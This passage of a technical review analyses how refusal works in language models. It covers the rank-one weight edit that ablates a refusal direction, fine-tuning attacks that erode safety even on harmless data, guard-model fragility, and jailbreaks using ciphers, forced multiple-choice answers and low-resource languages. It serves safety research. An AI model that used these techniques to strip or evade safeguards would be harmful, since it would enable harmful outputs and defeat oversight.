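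Yin and colleagues also studied the Llama model and found that its refusal score dropped only at the end. This late drop can be consistent with the first sentence settling the outcome, because Yamaguchi and colleagues' method finds where the text makes the outcome predictable, while the probe finds where the signal changes inside the model. For example, an opening sentence could lead to reasoning that always triggers the drop at the end. A reader could then predict compliance from that sentence while the probe's score was still high, so the trajectory would give a later warning than the text.

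The two studies also used different prompts. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the later reasoning must still affect the outcome for some requests. Measuring the refusal score in both complying and refusing runs of the same prompt would show whether the score predicts the outcome before the closing tokens.

Removing a refusal direction also increases harmful compliance less reliably in reasoning models than in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed directions from activations at the end of the prompt and from the whole chain of thought. Removing these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models they tested, but scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. The directions therefore probably carried information that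 the models also needed for ordinary reasoning.

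## Modelling fine-tuning attacks as movement in parameter space

A geometric account of a fine-tuning attack has to describe a path through parameter space and explain why moving along it stops the model from refusing. The clearest link between parameter space and activation space is the weight edit that has exactly the same effect as ablating the refusal direction from the activations.

### Ablation as a rank-one edit

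Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These are the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, the matrix that encodes position in models that have one, and the output matrices of the attention steps and of the small networks that follow them. Each matrix *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*W*),

where *r̂* is the refusal direction, with length 1, and *r̂*ᵀ*W* lists the dot product of *r̂* with each column of *W*. Output biases, the constants that some layers add, lose their component along *r̂* in the same way.

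The columns of *W* are the vectors that the matrix combines to form its output. Suppose they are (2, 1) and (0, 5), and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 2 and 4, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the first column and (2.4, 3.2) from the second. The new columns, (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8), are both at right angles to *r̂*, so no combination of them has a component along *r̂*. The change has rank one because both subtracted vectors are multiples of *r̂*.

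To see why this equals ablation, let *x* be the residual stream just before *W* writes to it, and let *t* be the input to *W*. The unedited matrix produces *x* + *Wt*. Ablation removes the component along *r̂* from this sum and leaves

*x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*) + *Wt* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*Wt*).

If ablation has already removed the component from everything written earlier, *r̂* · *x* is zero and the result is *x* + *W*′*t*. The same reasoning applies to each later matrix in turn. This argument has to start with the embedding matrix, and it fails if any matrix keeps its original weights.

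If a matrix wrote equally strongly in all 4,096 directions of Llama-3 8B's residual stream, removing one direction would change the matrix by only 1/64 of its length. A short movement in parameter space can therefore stop most refusals if it is in the right direction.

However, the identity shows only that a model without most of its refusals lies close to the original one. It does not show that fine-tuning moves the weights this way. Fine-tuning can also change the matrices that read from the residual stream, and it could stop refusals by making agreement more likely while the refusal direction stays active.

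### Sparse regions, basins and null spaces

In 2024, Wei and colleagues looked for the small sets of weights, or low-rank parts of weight matrices, on which a model's safety depends. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Wei and colleagues found that removing a specific 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had negligible effect.

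Peng and colleagues described a safety basin, a region around an aligned model's weights in which the model stays safe. Jain and colleagues explained safety training as a small change to the weights that sends unsafe inputs into a null space, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. For example, a matrix that ignores the second entry of its input maps (0, 3) to zero, discarding whatever the 3 represents.

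A wide basin and a few fragile directions can coexist. Springer and colleagues show that a random change of fixed length in *n* dimensions has, on average, *d*/*n* of its squared length in any *d* chosen dimensions. With eight billion weights and eight sensitive directions, that share is one billionth. Random changes would therefore make the surroundings of an aligned model look safe even if safety fell steeply along those eight directions.

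Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, so this calculation does not guarantee that fine-tuning is safe. It does suggest a defence, which is to find the sensitive directions and prevent fine-tuning from moving the weights along them.

### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Such a defence works best if the sensitive directions matter for safety and little else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned version's, then applied singular value decomposition, which splits this change into perpendicular directions ranked by how much of it lies along each. The top-ranked directions formed the candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate the same way from base models they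 had fine-tuned only on safe replies.

The models were then fine-tuned on mathematics problems, on harmful replies, or on a mixture containing 20% harmful replies. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace was about the same for harmful replies as for mathematics, and about the same as for a random subspace of equal size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for the harmful updates.

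The candidate directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. For the results in the table, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on the mixture but kept only the part of the update within a subspace of half the maximum size. Each cell gives accuracy on school mathematics, then a judge's average harmfulness score on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Top directions kept | Random directions kept | Whole update |
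|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 | 60% / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 | 73% / 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 | 81% / 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the top directions increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that these directions contribute to learning in general. The largest model fits this less well, because its top directions raised harmfulness by 0.30 and random ones by 0.18, while accuracy was the same for both. This could be weak evidence that the top directions are specific to harmfulness, though differences this small may be noise.

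They also tried the opposite projection, which removes the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random subspaces, but mathematical accuracy fell faster. Using this subspace as a filter would therefore remove more of the intended training than removing random directions would, with no extra safety.

To check whether a safety subspace might exist elsewhere in the weights, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. Their overlap measure takes a basis of perpendicular vectors for each of two subspaces, adds up the squared cosines between every vector in one basis and every vector in the other, and divides by the smaller number of dimensions. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional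 space have an expected overlap of 0.1.

Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly if they share a safety subspace. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. These two may have been more alike because both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. In the safety-tuned models, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, which the starting point cannot explain.

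Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. They took 5,000 prompts from each of one mathematics dataset and two datasets of harmful text, and recorded activations at the last token the model generated. Activations from the two harmful datasets sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with those from the mathematics dataset. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in either weights or activations.

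This conclusion is too strong for activations, because two groups can be easy to separate even when they occupy the same subspace. If harmless prompts had activations between (1, 0) and (2, 0), and harmful ones between (4, 0) and (5, 0), both groups would lie on the same line and their overlap would be 1. A threshold of 3 on the first coordinate would still separate them perfectly. The overlap results therefore do not contradict the separation that other researchers found along harmfulness and refusal directions.

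For weights, the experiments show that the directions in which alignment changed a model most are not specific to safety, though some other linear subspace could be. Arditi and colleagues' rank-one edit removes most refusals with little effect on general benchmarks, so it is a fairly selective linear change. But protecting the direction it uses may not be enough to preserve refusals, since fine-tuning can stop them in other ways.

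The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Suppose alignment moves one weight by 3 with no effect on refusal, and another by 0.1 with a large effect. Singular value decomposition of the weight change would rank the first direction higher. To find the second, researchers need to measure how much moving along each direction changes behaviour.

### A path that bends towards sensitive directions

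Springer and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, *F*. To compute it, one takes the gradient of a reply's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiplies the gradient by its own transpose, and averages over prompts and replies. The safety loss is the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately

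½ Δᵀ*F*Δ.

The eigenvectors of *F* are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the safety loss along its eigenvector. In this approximation, moving 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 8 raises the safety loss by ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04, while moving the same distance along a direction with eigenvalue 0 doesn't change it.

The theory then assumes three conditions, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

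1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions have large eigenvalues, and all the other eigenvalues add up to almost nothing.
2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to those sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The rate at which it turns, weighted by sensitivity, is at least *γ*.

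Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous movement down the gradient *g* of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time *t*, the change in the weights is approximately

−*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg*,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, because *g* starts nearly at right angles to them. The product *Hg* describes how the gradient changes along the path, and it can have a component there even when *g* has none. Displacement in the sensitive directions therefore grows as *t*². The safety loss depends on the square of that displacement, so it grows as *t*⁴.

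A model with two weights illustrates the steps. Let *x* affect only the new task and *y* affect safety. Both start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −*x* − *xy*, and the safety loss is 4*y*². At the start, changing *y* has no effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training moves only *x*. Once *x* is positive, increasing *y* also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to increase *y*. Early on, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *t*²/2, which makes the safety loss about *t*⁴. Doubling the training time from *t* = 0.1 to *t* = 0.2 therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16, from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

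If the gradient had pointed partly along *y* from the start, displacement would have grown in proportion to *t* and the safety loss in proportion to *t*². This case seems more likely when an attacker trains on harmful replies, since this changes safety behaviour directly. The fourth-power law mainly explains why harmless data can also remove refusals.

### Limits of the fourth-power law

The law can apply only during part of training. At the very start, even a slight overlap between the gradient and the sensitive directions can outweigh the *t*² movement, and later the approximations stop holding. In between, the law describes the log-probability of safe replies, not the attack success rate. A model may refuse almost every request until agreement becomes more likely than refusal, and then appear to fail suddenly.

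The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss is a term that grows as *t*⁴ minus an error that can grow as *t*³, which is larger for small *t*. If both constants are 1 and *t* = 0.1, the bound is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The argument needs a further condition, for example that the error depends only on movement within the sensitive directions. The two-weight model meets that condition, but Springer and colleagues do not show that language models do.

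The other assumptions are easier to relax. The main proof assumes that the aligned model's predictions match the ideal replies exactly, but an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on how the safety loss behaves near the starting point. Another appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate as the weights change, but the result then holds only if the curvature coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation. Real training takes finite steps on small batches of examples, so its path only approximates the continuous one.

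Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama-3.2 3B. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated *F* from 100 safe replies, after compressing each matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. However, 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the small sample guarantees some of this pattern.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, Δᵀ*F*Δ, from the resulting change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and explicitly harmful replies gave higher scores than ordinary harmless data. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because they damage safety. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, but their overlap score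 was not clearly higher than those of the harmless sets. The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank.

A high overlap score shows that the weights ended up in sensitive directions but not how they got there, because the score would be just as high if the gradient had pointed in those directions from the first step. Computing the score also requires the finished change in the weights, so it can be used to flag a trained model before safety testing but not to assess a dataset before training. Springer and colleagues measured neither *γ* nor the growth of safety loss over time, so the fourth-power law itself remains untested.

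Their results also contradict the claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama's score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems. Curvature may make damage likely in some cases, but these two runs give no evidence that damage is inevitable.

### Damage from data that seems compatible with safety

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning is safe when its gradients conflict little with safety. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for low conflict. They used two methods to select low-conflict examples. One compared each example's gradient with the gradient from explicitly harmful data, and the other came from earlier work on harmless examples that damage safety. The table shows attack success rates for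 the standard chat model and two versions with extra refusal training.

| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict, harmful-gradient method | Low conflict, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

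Choosing low-conflict examples usually reduced the damage but never came close to preventing it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can become unsafe even when its first step looks safe. It does not show that curvature was responsible, because examples can have low conflict with harmful data without being orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Training lasted only about 25 updates, so testing the fourth-power law would require measurements during those updates, before the attack success rate levels off.

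Guo and colleagues also estimated curvature, using 100 examples each for safety and science questions. The equal sample sizes make this comparison more informative than a single spectrum. In the baseline model, the leading direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for safety and 27.1% for science questions. This supports the claim that safety depends on relatively few directions.

Other measurements fit Springer and colleagues' theory less well. Extra safety training lowered the largest safety eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so the aligned model was much less sensitive to small changes than the baseline. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In one matrix of the final layer, it became 11.2 times as large, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

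Guo and colleagues argue that this sharpening disrupts a route from the model's representation of harm to its refusal. But they compute curvature from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, so the increase could instead result from the model becoming less likely to refuse. For a single choice between refusing and answering, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of refusal. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which can increase measured curvature a hundredfold. The same effect could explain why curvature fell after safety training.

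They also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the first position of the reply. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal. Only a normalization step and the conversion to word probabilities come after that activation, so copying it would restore almost all of the preference even if the damage had occurred much earlier. The result therefore does not establish their conclusion that the cause is in the final layer.

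Their evidence that refusal is easy to restore is stronger. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Refusal scores also continued to rise through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but agreement scores rose further. Both results suggest that fine-tuning overrides refusal more than it erases what the model needs to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning is consistent with this.

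Starting the reply with an apology also lowered attack success, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. This is weaker evidence that a representation of harm survives, because Qi and colleagues found that even base models usually continue a refusal once it has begun.

### Fine-tuning guard models

Some developers use a separate guard model to classify requests to a chat model, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when guard models are trained further for a particular use. They used LoRA to fine-tune Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

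For each guard, they found a safety subspace in its activations before fine-tuning. They combined the variation within harmful and harmless prompts with the difference between the two groups' average activations, giving that difference a heavy weight. They then kept the 32 leading directions. In a separate run, they added a penalty for moving the activations of 80 safety prompts within this fixed subspace. The table shows refusals on 20 harmful prompts and the average movement within the subspace at the last layer.

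| Guard model | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | With the penalty | Movement without / with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 48.6 / 30.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 46.0 / 38.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 17.2 / 17.2 |

Hossain and colleagues propose that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. Their main evidence is the collapse of Granite Guardian, in which 77% of the change in activations lay within the safety subspace. Afterwards, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was 0.00, and every reply was ambiguous, meaning it neither refused nor complied.

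An exact zero is surprising after fewer than 200 training updates. It would mean that the model's average activation had become identical for harmful and harmless prompts. A numerical failure or an otherwise broken model could produce the same measurements, so this case is weak evidence without a repeat run.

The refusal counts are also hard to interpret because Hossain and colleagues looked for keywords in only 20 replies per model, and models of the LlamaGuard type normally answer with a "safe" or "unsafe" label instead of an apology. This label format may explain why 90% of LlamaGuard-3's replies were ambiguous before any fine-tuning, and why its refusal rate then rose. A better test would compare the guards' labels with the correct ones on a large set of requests.

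The evidence from WildGuard is somewhat better, because Hossain and colleagues also tested it on four standard sets of harmful requests and had LlamaGuard-3 judge the replies. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. Fine-tuning did far less damage here than Guo and colleagues found in an ordinary chat model, so the results do not show that guard models are generally more fragile.

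The penalty's success does not confirm the geometric explanation either, because refusals recovered from 5% to 20% even though the penalty barely changed WildGuard's movement within the safety subspace. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the separation between harmful and harmless activations matters more than how far they move. But separation alone did not predict WildGuard's behaviour. After fine-tuning, the distance between the two groups divided by their spread rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while refusals fell from 35% to 5%.

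### Freezing or projecting out a fixed subspace

The accounts by Ponkshe and colleagues and by Springer and colleagues are less at odds than they appear, because safety may respond strongly to a few directions even if most of the change during alignment lies elsewhere. The evidence that a few directions dominate safety curvature is reasonably good, but none of these studies shows that the same directions are unimportant for other abilities. Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was for safety and for science questions, but did not test whether the leading directions were the same.

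A developer who wants to protect a subspace during fine-tuning faces a different problem under each account. If safety shares its directions with general learning, blocking updates along them will preserve refusals but hinder learning of the new skill. If the sensitive directions are separate but change during training, blocking updates along the original ones will barely affect learning but may stop protecting refusals.

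Springer and colleagues argue that curvature will defeat a fixed projection by bending the path back into the sensitive directions. Their main theorem does not establish this, because it describes training with no projection, as when a developer checks only that the first update looks safe. If the developer removes the sensitive component from every update, the weights cannot move in the original sensitive directions. In the two-weight model, blocking every change to *y* keeps both *y* and the safety loss at 0, however much changing *y* would reduce the fine-tuning loss.

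A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight model is 4(*y* + *x*²/2)² instead. At the starting point, *y* is still the only sensitive direction, and the developer blocks it. Training then moves *x* to *t* and leaves *y* at 0, but the safety loss is again *t*⁴. The projection still blocks only *y*, but the sensitive direction has rotated away from *y* as *x* changed.

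Re-estimating the sensitive directions during training would address this, but would require repeatedly computing gradients on safety examples. Whether it is necessary depends on how fast the directions turn in real models. Springer and colleagues derive a bound on the rotation but do not measure it, and Guo and colleagues report changes in the size of the curvature, not in its direction. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of the same model with no projection, a fixed projection and a regularly updated one. If refusals survived only with the updated projection, rotation would be the likely cause.

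Freezing particular weights protects less than blocking a subspace across the whole model, because frozen weights still receive inputs from layers that can change. In the null-space example, a matrix whose output doesn't depend on the second entry of its input maps (0, 3) to zero. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes that input to (1, 3), the output is no longer zero, although the matrix is the same. Freezing the weights that safety training changed is therefore not enough to preserve their effect.

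Limiting the whole update seems to delay the damage. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their standard Llama model on 100 harmless examples, attack success rose to 75.4% if they trained all the weights, but was 2.4% if they used LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. LoRA does not single out safety directions, so its advantage with 100 examples may come from changing the model less.

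All of these restrictions require the developer to control the training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce a projection or a penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can omit it, or apply the rank-one edit without any training.

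## Testing the account on attacks it was not built from

Researchers have mostly checked refusal and harmfulness directions against attacks they already knew. In a stricter test, they fix the direction, layer, token position and threshold in advance, then predict which prompts will succeed in a type of attack they did not use to make those choices. The predictions have to distinguish prompts that succeed from prompts that fail, because if an attack works on 90% of requests, predicting success every time gives 90% accuracy without using the activations.

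### Holding out one attack at a time

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran a version of this test, although they trained new probes to predict jailbreak success instead of using a refusal direction. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The methods included many-shot prompts, respelled words and prefix injection, which tells the model how to open its reply. The reported total of 10,800 attempts is 300 more than 35 × 300, so it may include the plain requests. The five open models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median attack succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model, as scored by the HarmBench classifier.

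The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. One probe was linear, so it could use only a single direction. The two non-linear probes were a network with one hidden layer of eight units and a small transformer. When the training and test prompts came from the same attacks, accuracy was above 80% for the Mistral model and both Llama models, and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen.

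Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically under 70% and often below chance. Few probes exceeded 80%, and the non-linear probes did about as poorly as the linear ones. All the probes did consistently better on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts and that no universal direction explains them all.

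A probe can also fail this test because it learned to identify which attack was used instead of whether the attack succeeded. Suppose one template succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%. A probe that only identifies the template would be right 90% of the time on these two but would have no basis for predicting the results of a third. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures in their data, but this removes the shortcut only if the balance holds within each attack. The poor results on new attacks are therefore compatible with a shared mechanism that the probes did not need to detect to fit their training data. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not capture.

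A badly placed threshold could also explain some of the low accuracy. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it would show whether the probes themselves had stopped working. Some of the results must also be based on few successful attacks, since the best attack on Llama-3.2 3B worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had picked up anything causal by using them to shift middle-layer activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector at every token. For the non-linear probes, they adjusted each activation by gradient descent until the probe's prediction had moved a set distance. They chose settings that barely affected scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The probe with one hidden layer had the largest effects. Pushing towards compliance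 nearly doubled the attack success rate, and pushing the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data.

Kirch and colleagues infer that the features behind jailbreak success are encoded non-linearly. But gradient descent finds a different shift for each activation, while the linear method adds the same vector to all of them, so gradient descent could work better just because it is more flexible. The models were also answering plain requests without jailbreak prompts, so the experiment is evidence that these shifts can control a model's behavior, but not of how any particular jailbreak works.

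Other work gives mixed results on whether a fixed probe carries over to new attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a harm probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 produced by an adaptive attack. The attacked prompts scored 66.4 points lower than the plain ones on average, and even the highest-scoring one fell clearly below the threshold, so the misses were not simply due to a badly placed threshold. The probe also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792, so it was partly detecting the source of the text.

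Probes did transfer in *BASIS* (2026), which studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is given to read. In Qwen3 8B, probes trained on any one of six types of injection also detected the other five. This is an easier task than the one Kirch and colleagues set, because the probes only had to detect an injected instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it.

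### Requests that the model has to decode

Held-out tests are informative only about the kinds of attack they include. Ball and colleagues left out attacks in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, and in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Such attacks are prominent in work on deployed systems. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. Because the collection was selected, this share does not show how common ciphers are among all attacks.

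A model may recover the meaning of an encoded request inside its layers as it reads, or only when it writes out the decoded text. In the second case, which does not arise with persona prompts, the activation at the end of the prompt may carry no sign of harm. Its projection onto the refusal direction will then be low because nothing raised it, so it would be misleading to say that the attack suppressed refusal. The code prompts that Chua and colleagues measured in Llama, which resembled harmless requests in every layer, may be an example.

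A test that restores the missing component would also need to include harmless requests in the same cipher for comparison. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends the same control for behavioural tests. Because a model that refuses everything in Base64 does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the paper compares the same harmful and benign items in plain text and in encoded form.

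*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) distinguishes failing to represent harm from failing to act on it. It tested two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in each of eight simple encodings. WildGuard blocked none of the encoded prompts, and Llama Guard 3 blocked two, both in ROT13. The study separately measured whether the base models could write out the hidden text, because a model that cannot decode a request cannot represent the harm in it.

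The same check matters for the models researchers usually use to study refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1 8B could not decode Base64. If such a model does not refuse an encoded request, it has probably just misunderstood it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and languages with little training data often produced less harmful answers than their low refusal rates would suggest. The paper predicts that these attacks will become more dangerous as models get better at reading ciphers and these languages.

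Zhu and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. The team put science questions inside each jailbreak and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The study did not record activations, so it cannot show when these models begin to represent an encoded request as harmful.

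Two larger open models, Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave at least somewhat harmful replies to 20.9% and 17.8% of requests in Base64. After researchers pruned some of the models' weights, these rates fell to 2.0% and 3.1%. This suggests that encoded and plain requests may depend on some of the same mechanisms when the model produces its answer, even if the model represents them differently at the end of the prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the pruned models could still decode Base64 as well as before.

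Measuring activations in the reply may not be enough if the reply is also encoded, because a direction computed from harmful replies in plain English may miss the same content in Base64. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found in *Jailbroken* that encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, but doing both worked best by far. They suggest that a model's refusals depend partly on what it has already written.

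### Forcing a multiple-choice answer

Some changes of format stop refusals without hiding anything. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also made an open version of each question by removing the options, and sampled several answers from Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Even when a model refused the open version most of the time, it almost never refused the multiple-choice version. It also answered the multiple-choice version of these questions correctly about as often as it did for questions whose open version it never refused.

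Epifantsev and colleagues computed a refusal direction from BeaverTails prompts, without using WMDP. In layer 11 of Llama, open-ended WMDP questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The direction therefore generalized to WMDP, at least in Llama. In Qwen, the difference was much smaller and was based on only 67 refused questions.

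The instruction to reply with a single letter was the cause. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I". On 154 questions that it usually refused, the probability of that opening was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without this instruction, and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. A sentence that only described the task as multiple choice had far less effect.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

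The evidence for competition is weaker than it looks. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one letter less likely must make something else more likely, and even then refusal reached only 5%. The heads also lie in roughly the last quarter of the model, so they cannot have caused the low cosine in layer 11. The instruction seems to weaken the refusal signal early on and, separately, to favour a letter in layers near the output. Restoring the lost component in layer 11 would show how much the early change matters.

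### Refusal in other languages

Translation allows a cleaner test because it changes a request's form while largely keeping its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing a direction computed only from English prompts greatly increased compliance across languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more.

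Translating a request can get it past refusal, even though Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. With less separation, many harmful prompts would produce too weak a signal to trigger refusal.

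Llama refused nearly all harmful prompts in German and very few in Yoruba, yet the silhouette score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group. The silhouette score does not predict which languages are vulnerable. A more direct measure would compare the prompts' projection onto the shared direction with the level at which the model starts to refuse.

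In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts in each language after Ivanova removed a direction computed from English or one of the new languages.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
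| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are misleading on their own because the model already complied with most of these prompts before any intervention. Ivanova therefore calculated what share of the original refusals disappeared when each direction was removed. Removing the English direction cut the refusal rate in Bashkir from 12.1% to 2.3%, a reduction of about 81%. Removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled the refusal rate in Bashkir.

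Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian, where the refusal rate fell from 75.3% to 28.1%, and about 30% in English. Removing a random direction would show how much of this effect is general disruption.

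The weak results for Bashkir may come from how the refusal direction was extracted, rather than from refusal working differently in that language. A difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts can capture refusal only if the model refuses the harmful ones, and in Bashkir it seldom did. The layer may also be wrong, since the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one in layer 30 but more similar to it around layers 35 to 40. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The shared direction can still cause refusals in these languages, but the prompts do not activate it enough.

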